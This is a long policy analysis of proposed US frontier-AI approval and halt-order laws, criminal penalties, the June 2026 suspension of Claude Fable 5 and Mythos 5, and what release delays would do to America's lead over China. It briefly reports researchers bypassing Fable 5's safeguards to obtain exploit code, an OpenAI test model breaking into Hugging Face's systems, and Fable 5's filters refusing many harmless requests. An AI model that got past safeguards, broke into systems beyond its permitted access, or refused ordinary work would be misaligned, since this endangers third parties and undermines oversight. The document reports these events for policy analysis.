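Better evidence exists in the records of OpenRouter and the large hosts. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, some customers must have cut their use. Economists call the share of lost customers who go to a particular rival the diversion ratio, and competition authorities use it to judge mergers. The hosts could calculate how much of DeepSeek's lost traffic went to other Chinese models, to American open models and to closed models. They could do the same for Ergo's first months on sale, to see whether it takes users from Kimi and GLM or from Claude and GPT.

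A similar test applies to supply. If restrictions create American open models, we should see developers announce releases they had not already planned, without raising prices or tightening licences. Ergo and Nemotron 4 would not be evidence of this, because Amazon and Nvidia were already working on them. If Amazon raised Ergo's price or tightened its licence soon after a ban, the ban would have given it a protected market without adding to supply.

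## What approval backed by criminal penalties would require

The second policy under debate in Washington would require approval, backed by criminal penalties, before the release of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. Many lawmakers want some federal control over these models, but most of their bills are milder.

### Four designs

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to start selling access the same day. Its position would depend on the kind of rule in force:

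- **Publish and audit:** the developer must publish a plan for managing serious risks, follow it, and let an outside auditor check that it does. It can release the model on 1 March.
- **Voluntary testing:** the developer may give the government early access and wait for the results, or it may decline. It can still release on 1 March.
- **Halt power:** the developer can release on 1 March, but an official or a court can order it to stop after finding a danger that the law defines.
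- **Approval regime:** the developer must wait until the authority says yes, even if that takes until June.

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in the first years of the debate, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The think tank now sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks instead. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this type. The main federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It combines publishing and auditing duties with a halt power.

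A halt power and an approval regime differ most when the authority does not act. If it lacks the staff to review models, a halt power lets a dangerous model be released unexamined, while an approval regime keeps a safe one off the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

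The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If, for illustration, each released six models a year and each review took 30 days, the authority would need at least three full teams working without a break to complete 30 reviews, or 900 days of work, a year. A House Republican bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

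A deadline can turn a requirement to get approval into a requirement to give notice and wait. American merger law requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait, usually 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials have acted. A model law built this way would guarantee time for testing, but an agency could not block a release by failing to act. None of the published accounts of the approval bills mentions such a deadline.

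### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Design | Models covered | Who decides | Test | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval | Advanced models; threshold not reported | A new Commerce Department regulator | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Approval, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Advanced models that meet technical criteria | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Safety requirements set by the department | Development pauses until the agency exists |
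| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Compulsory testing before release | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Department of Energy | Taking part in the testing programme | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Compulsory testing and standards, plus a power to block | Frontier models | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI | Government standards; "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order | Most duties start after 18 months |
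| FRONTIER Act, July text (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish and audit, plus a halt power | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders last 45 days, then 90 at a time |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Halt power | Over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in revenue the year before | Homeland Security | A serious incident | Companies report incidents within 15 days |
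| Anthropic's draft | Test and audit, plus a halt power | The most powerful models | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | Evaluators report within 72 hours |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill a full licensing regime. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Its penalties had not been reported in the first days after its introduction, so it is unclear whether releasing a model without approval would be a crime.

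The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines an approval requirement with prison penalties. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and separate approval before deploying each one. A new department could also order a company to disconnect a model from the internet, modify it or disable it.

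A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is harder to classify. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that the bill would bar release until a model met a federal programme's safety criteria, but that the fine would apply to developers who had not taken part in the programme. If taking part is enough, the bill requires testing rather than approval, because a developer could still release a model that tested badly.

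The SAFE AI Act also falls between two designs. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but developers would not need a permit for each release. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of these duties would begin in September 2028, but the emergency power would apply almost at once. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

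The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) may not cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also has a revenue threshold, and a new model has earned nothing in the year before its launch, so the shutdown power would not apply in its first months unless officials counted it as part of an older product.

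Anthropic's draft bill would leave the final decision to a federal judge in Washington. Commerce would have to convince the judge that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

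### How a FRONTIER Act halt order would work

The FRONTIER Act is an example of a detailed halt power. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, it would cover xAI's Grok 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

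The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as Anthropic's draft does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it covers more causes, including help with chemical or nuclear weapons and theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

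Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The Secretary would normally have given the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close.
2. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. If the developer applied on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April.
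4. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest.
5. A final order issued on 10 April would need written findings and would lapse on 9 July, unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore have to obey the order for about six weeks with no ordinary appeal. After that, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but it would have to defer to the Secretary's reasonable judgements about the danger.

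The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with the developer, probably including a cloud company selling the model. It would cover modified copies but bind only people connected to the developer, so a stranger who had already downloaded published weights would probably remain free to use them.

On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan had not released the full revised text by 29 November, so it is unclear whether the July penalties will remain.

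### Releasing without approval and defying an order

A law could make it a crime to release a model without approval or to defy an order to stop. To prove unapproved release, prosecutors would have to show that the law covered the model, that the accused released it without permission, and that the accused had the required state of mind, but not that the model was dangerous. To prove defiance of an order, they would start from a document that names the developer and the model and describes what must stop, so the accused could hardly claim not to have known what the law forbade.

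American law already has crimes of the first kind. Selling a new drug without the Food and Drug Administration's approval is a federal crime, punishable by up to a year in prison even if the seller did not mean to break the law, and up to three years if the seller intended to defraud or mislead. But drug regulation depends on decades of rules about which products need approval and what trials their makers must run.

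| Proposal | What triggers the penalty | Maximum penalty | State of mind | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Violating the act | 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation; forfeiture of assets | Reckless | Certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Defying a halt order | 10 years and $1 million; civil penalty of $10 million a day | Wilful for the crime | Anyone bound by the order, and anyone who directs or procures a violation |
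| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Releasing a model without taking part in testing | $1 million a day | Not reported | The developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | Not reported | The company |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Violating its requirements | Civil penalties; amount not announced | Not announced | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
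| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs' office, mentions only civil penalties for the SAFE AI Act. The FRONTIER Act reserves criminal penalties for violations of halt orders. A large developer that failed to publish its safety framework would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

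A conviction can depend on the state of mind the law requires. "Wilful" usually means that people knew their conduct was unlawful, while "reckless" means that they knowingly ignored a serious risk. Suppose a law required approval to release models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a chief executive released one without approval after staff put its total at 9 × 10²⁵. If the staff had left out some fine-tuning and the true total was 1.1 × 10²⁶, the executive would probably not be guilty under a law that required wilfulness. The executive might be guilty under a law that required only recklessness if the staff had warned that their count was unreliable.

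Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would make it a crime for employees of AI companies to deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys a civilian population.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and get approval before releasing high-risk systems. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A prosecutor would have to prove that an executive knowingly signed a false statement, which is a narrower question than whether a model was safe.

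### Export licences already combine permission with prison

Export-control law already backs an approval requirement with criminal penalties. Anyone who wilfully exports a controlled item without a Commerce Department licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Sanders–Casar bill sets the same maximum prison term.

Commerce can use this power without writing a general rule, by sending one company an "is informed" letter telling it that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company would have fewer ways to challenge such a letter than the FRONTIER Act would provide.

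The export-control power covers only foreign access. That includes giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, but a developer needs no export licence to serve American citizens. Commerce therefore could not use this law to keep an unsafe model from Americans, except where a company cannot tell its customers apart and has to shut everyone out. The rules also exclude published software, so an American laboratory that kept its weights private would be more exposed to licensing than one that published them.

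The administration's stated policy, by contrast, is voluntary review. Under Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, developers can let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. It mainly addresses models that are good at hacking.

The Commerce letter to Anthropic followed ten days later, and officials reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to decline the voluntary review. Hashim and colleagues go further, saying the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. On that view, developers already face a kind of approval regime, but one with no published standard, no deadline and no way to appeal.

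Two of the proposals would limit this informal power. Under the FRONTIER Act, halt orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on those grounds. Officials could still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army, so courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason. Anthropic's draft would likewise stop every other agency from suspending a model.

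### What prison terms would add to fines

Senator Schiff argues that the AI industry has "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, proposes independent monitors inside the companies. His argument about incentives supports mandatory rules, but it does not by itself show that breaking them should be a crime.

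The argument for prison terms is that fines are too small to deter the largest AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's fine of $1 million a day equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million equals about 80 minutes, and the Kill Switch Act's $20 million equals about two hours and 40 minutes. If a company of that size expected a new model to increase its sales by an eighth, the added revenue from defying any of the three would exceed the fine.

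Larger fines could make releasing a model without approval unprofitable. A fine of 5% of yearly revenue would cost Anthropic more than $3 billion. But shareholders bear the fines, while the executives who made the decision may keep their jobs and bonuses. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. The threat of prison could also help an engineer or lawyer refuse an order to release a model without approval, since refusing would be the safe choice.

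However, the government can also hold individuals accountable without new criminal penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court must issue an injunction once the government shows that someone has violated a halt order or is about to. Judges can already jail people for contempt of court if they defy an injunction. The Sanders–Casar bill would also let the government withdraw a company's authorisation to operate, which would threaten its whole business rather than a few hours of revenue. For the leading American developers, whose models run on their own or their partners' computers, an enforceable order may deter as effectively as a criminal statute. Criminal liability adds most when a release cannot be undone, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a later order would come too late.

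Prosecutors would also have trouble using the penalty against some developers. A Chinese company with no American staff could release a model from Hangzhou, and its executives would face little risk unless they travelled abroad.

### Vague standards and prosecutors' discretion

Due process requires a criminal law to tell people clearly what it forbids, partly so that police and prosecutors can't decide for themselves whom to charge. An approval regime could meet this requirement if it defined covered models by a number, such as training compute or cost. The requirement would be harder to meet if the definition depended on what a model can do.

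The Sanders–Casar bill illustrates the difficulty. Crowell & Moring lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. An OpenAI model under test has already broken into Hugging Face's systems. If any one criterion were enough, some existing models might count as superintelligence, and their developers would risk prosecution under the permanent ban. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could not be sure whether the ban covered its model until after extensive testing.

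Approval standards can also be vague. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion. If its probability were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million, and almost any successful model would pass. At one in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and many would fail. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart. The July text avoids the worst of this problem because it attaches no prison term to the auditors' judgement.

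Critics of approval also worry that if the same administration decided on approvals and brought prosecutions, it could favour friendly companies and delay others. Their fear has some basis, since the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Neither event proves that officials acted out of hostility, and the Commerce Department gave a security reason for the June suspension. But an approval law would give the same officials broader power, which future administrations would inherit.

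Independent verifiers, written reasons and quick court review would reduce the risk of abuse. Anthropic's draft would reduce it further by having a judge decide, though this would be slower. Limiting the crime to defying an order would remove most of the vagueness, since the order itself would state what the developer had to do. People could still dispute whether the order was justified, but the July FRONTIER text bars anyone from contesting the validity of a final order in an enforcement case. A person who thought an order was unlawful would therefore have to challenge it in court first and obey it in the meantime.

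Criminal penalties could also make it harder to learn about problems. Most of the proposals depend on companies reporting incidents and opening their records to evaluators, but an employee who might go to prison has a reason to say little and consult a lawyer. Lawmakers could protect people who report promptly and keep criminal penalties for those who conceal problems or defy regulators, but the published accounts of the approval bills do not describe this protection.

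Industry groups object to strict rules more generally. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has said that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The association wants one national standard that overrides state laws.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 in the Senate against 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need 31 more votes in a full House and 11 more in the Senate.

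President Trump is likely to resist mandatory rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and objects to anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with company leaders in September is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation. It relies on internal and external auditors, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire external ones by 31 December.

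Some sponsors hope to act before the new Congress meets on 3 January, when every pending bill lapses. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, says Congress can pass the Kill Switch Act by then. Obernolte wants to pass a Republican bill from the summer in the same period. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised version.

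The dispute over state laws could block agreement even among lawmakers who want federal rules. Industry's main reason to accept a federal law is that it might replace state laws. All three of the leading bills now preserve stronger state laws, and Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that barred states from setting stricter rules. If companies can't get relief from state rules, they have less reason to press Republicans to support a halt power.

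Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees. Of the bills that include approval, the Sanders–Casar bill has no Republican sponsor, and its pause on development goes well beyond what most Democrats have proposed. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and its sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in late November.

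A halt power is therefore the more likely of the two designs to become law in 2027. It appears in bills from both parties and in Anthropic's draft, and it is so similar to what Commerce did in June that the administration may find it hard to call it excessive. If Congress adds prison terms, they would be more likely, judging by the July FRONTIER text, to apply to people who defy an order than to people who release a model without approval.

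## Whether approval would cost American developers their lead

Opponents of an approval regime often say that it would help China. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for tighter rules as a conspiracy against AI that pleased only China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Approval would make American models come out later.
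2. Later releases would shorten the American lead.
3. Chinese developers would face no equal delay.

Officials held up two American releases in June 2026, so there is some evidence about how long such delays last and what they cost.

### The two releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

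On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept selling its others. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

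The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the suspension kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get from a Chinese model.

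To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). He also confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

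On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, and that OpenAI had told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials would approve customers case by case.

According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The article also cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI launched the model widely that month, so general customers waited at least 12 days longer than planned. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the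 long-term default".

Neither delay is a good measure of how long a statutory review would take, because Commerce stopped Fable 5 after its release and OpenAI agreed to stagger its launch. A statutory review might be quicker if the law provided a published test and enough reviewers, but could be much slower if it didn't.

A review might also add no delay if it ran alongside the developer's own tests. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Government reviewers could have done an approval review in those same weeks. However, that testing did not prevent a suspension three days after launch. Any approval regime would also need a way to stop models whose flaws are found later, so a permit would not protect a developer from a later delay.

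### Effects on customers and rivals

No published figure isolates the harm the suspension did to Anthropic or its customers. The closest evidence comes from Ramp, which issues business payment cards and tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share rose to 43.8% in August.

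The suspension therefore did not drive away a noticeable number of business customers. But Anthropic might have grown faster without it. A count of paying customers also would not show whether a company had moved half its work to a rival while keeping its Anthropic subscription.

The effect may have been small partly because few businesses relied on Fable 5. Ramp calls its adoption "mediocre". In Ramp's July figures, which Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, both more than Fable 5. Customers could buy Fable 5 throughout July, so the suspension can't directly explain its low share. Willison attributes the low share to price.

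A 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 cost OpenAI roughly $340 million at most, less than 1% of a year's revenue. Willison quotes a press report that OpenAI's annualised revenue jumped 35% during the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, helped by the model's July launch. That is a rise of about $10 billion a year, or $28 million a day. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.6 caused all of the rise and that sales jumped on the first day. The loss was probably smaller, since sales take time to build.

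Some analysts see a greater harm in lost trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the market's response to the suspension. They say Z.ai released the model the next day and marketed it on the promise of access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, also advertised its model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that these events were not a coincidence.

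The suspension may well have shaped the advertising, but it can't have led to the models. Z.ai must have finished training GLM-5.2 before the letter arrived, since CAISI dates the release to 16 June, four days later. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as turning to Qwen, but both had already chosen it in 2025.

Chinese models had also processed at least 30% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter every week since February. Showing that GLM-5.2 benefited would require comparing its customers' earlier use of Claude with their use after 12 June, and nobody has published such a comparison. Even so, foreign governments may remember the episode when they next choose a supplier.

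### How much lead a late release costs

The effect of a late release depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. Let *L* be the capability lag in months. Suppose approval delays the American model by *d* months. Chinese developers can't distil a model through its API until it is on sale, so some of their own progress comes later too. Call the share of the delay that is passed on to them *s*. The American release then moves back by *d* months, the Chinese one moves back by *sd*, and the new lag is

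*L* − (1 − *s*)*d*

If the lag is six months and a one-month delay occurs, with half of that delay passed on, the new lag is 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 months. The table shows the new lag for other values, also starting from six months. The 12-day row matches the length of the GPT-5.6 delay.

| Delay to American releases | None passed on (*s* = 0) | A quarter passed on | Half passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
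| 12 days | 5.6 months | 5.7 months | 5.8 months |
| 1 month | 5.0 months | 5.25 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 3.75 months | 4.5 months |

Nobody has measured *s*, but an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, implies a value. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The paper says China would take that long because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Closing a six-month gap in 12 months means moving at half the usual speed, so *s* would be 0.5. It would be two thirds for a four-month gap and one third for an eight-month gap.

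*s* is probably lower than that for a delayed release. If American companies stopped work, China would run out of new American algorithms to use and new models to distil. Under an approval regime, the companies would keep working, and their ideas would still spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft.

If every American model came out a month late, the lag would be half a month shorter, and this reduction would not grow over time because the gaps between releases would stay the same. Half a month is about the margin of error in CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the change would be hard to detect.

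The formula covers only released models. Approval would not affect American laboratories' compute, which Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. A release delay could slow development mainly by reducing revenue. Suppose a company has Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year, and a new model would raise its sales by an eighth. A month's delay would cost it about $680 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. A company could absorb that once, but a six-month delay for every model would seriously reduce what it could spend on training.

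### Rules that slow development itself

A rule that slows American research would shrink the lead more, because the loss grows every year. At nine tenths of its former pace, the United States would make 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12. If China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year. The next table shows the effect of different slowdowns on a six-month lead. Its last column assumes that China slows by half as much as the United States.

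| American pace | Lead lost per year if China keeps its pace | Time until a six-month lead is gone | Time if half the slowdown passes to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 1.2 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Three quarters | 3 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| Half | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Complete stop | 12 months | 6 months | 1 year |

Several proposals would slow American developers on purpose. One option from the AI Futures Project would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving their models. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The group accepts that China might not follow, and estimates that the United States could slow down on its own for about a year at most before having to speed up again.

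An approval rule could also slow development if it covered use inside the company, since laboratories increasingly use their latest models to help build new ones. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover internal use because it requires permission to develop a model. The June letter had some of this effect because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories. A law that required permission only to sell a model would let those engineers keep working with it.

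### China's own release checks

Chinese developers also need permission before they launch a public generative AI service. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and file each service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and that products must display their filing numbers. Providers are responsible for what their models write, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist them. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

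The rules have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing models often. Moonshot alone released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in the autumn. But the number of filings doesn't show how long each model waited, and the checks differ from those American lawmakers propose. Chinese regulators are largely concerned with the content a service provides to the Chinese public. The 2023 rules also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so posting weights on an American site does not by itself require a filing.

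These checks do little to answer the worry about American delays, because the measured lag already includes any delay they cause Chinese developers. If the assessment held back Kimi K3 by a month, the lag of about six months includes that month. Only a new Chinese delay would offset a new American one. If American developers were delayed by a month and half of that delay passed on to Chinese developers, the lag would shrink to about five and a half months, and a new Chinese delay of half a month would bring it back to six.

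Beijing's draft export controls might add such a delay for the largest open-weight models. The wait looks short so far, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within six days of the first notice. The belief that Chinese developers would face no equal delay is therefore mostly right for now, but Beijing could change that by refusing licences or granting them slowly.

### Caution under threat of prison

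Executives' own caution may delay a release longer than the official review does. Those who could go to prison for an unlawful release have reason to wait even when their company would gain by going ahead. Suppose a company would gain $680 million by releasing a model a month early, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that prosecutors would call the release a crime. If the punishment were a $1 billion fine, the expected cost would be $20 million, and the company would go ahead. If it were ten years in prison, few chief executives would take that risk for their shareholders. They might order another month of tests, or apply for approval of a model that the law didn't cover.

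Anthropic's response in June fits this pattern. The order applied to foreign nationals, but the company also cut off its American customers rather than risk a criminal breach. Its new classifier, another cautious step, blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so American customers got a slightly worse product as well as a later one. The law did not cause all of this caution, because Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many harmless requests at launch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality, which would make a narrower response possible next time.

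Evidence from older licensed industries is mixed. American banks and their staff can face criminal charges for wilfully breaking money-laundering rules, and in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most banks along the south-west border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of those customers had probably done nothing wrong. Congress began requiring proof in 1962 that new drugs work, and the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half afterwards. Part of that fall had other causes, since Britain also saw fewer new drugs then.

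Hiring more reviewers might shorten approval delays. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the time to approve a standard drug fell by roughly half within a decade. Funding for reviewers may therefore matter as much to an AI licensing system as the wording of its penalties.

Officials have an incentive to be too cautious, because they would be publicly blamed for approving a model that later helped someone attack a hospital. They would face less blame for delaying a safe model by three months, since the people who would have benefited wouldn't know what they had missed. A deadline for decisions would limit this bias.

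### Why published weights would face a stricter review

Any approver would have good reason to be stricter with published weights than with a model sold through an API. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within a day of the letter, then add a classifier, send blocked requests to a weaker model, and keep customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. OpenAI could start with a few trusted customers. None of this works for weights that anyone can download, because users can switch off outside filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

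An approver would therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards. For example, it might be reasonable to approve Fable 5 for sale through an API, but publishing its weights would come close to publishing Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The approver also could not reverse the release of open weights. Suppose officials discover a dangerous flaw a week after release. If the model is available only through an API, the developer can fix or withdraw it, so attackers have had one week to use the flaw. If the weights are public, attackers can use the flaw for as long as it stays useful, perhaps two years, or about 100 weeks. To accept the same expected exposure, the approver would have to believe such a flaw was about 100 times less likely in the open model.

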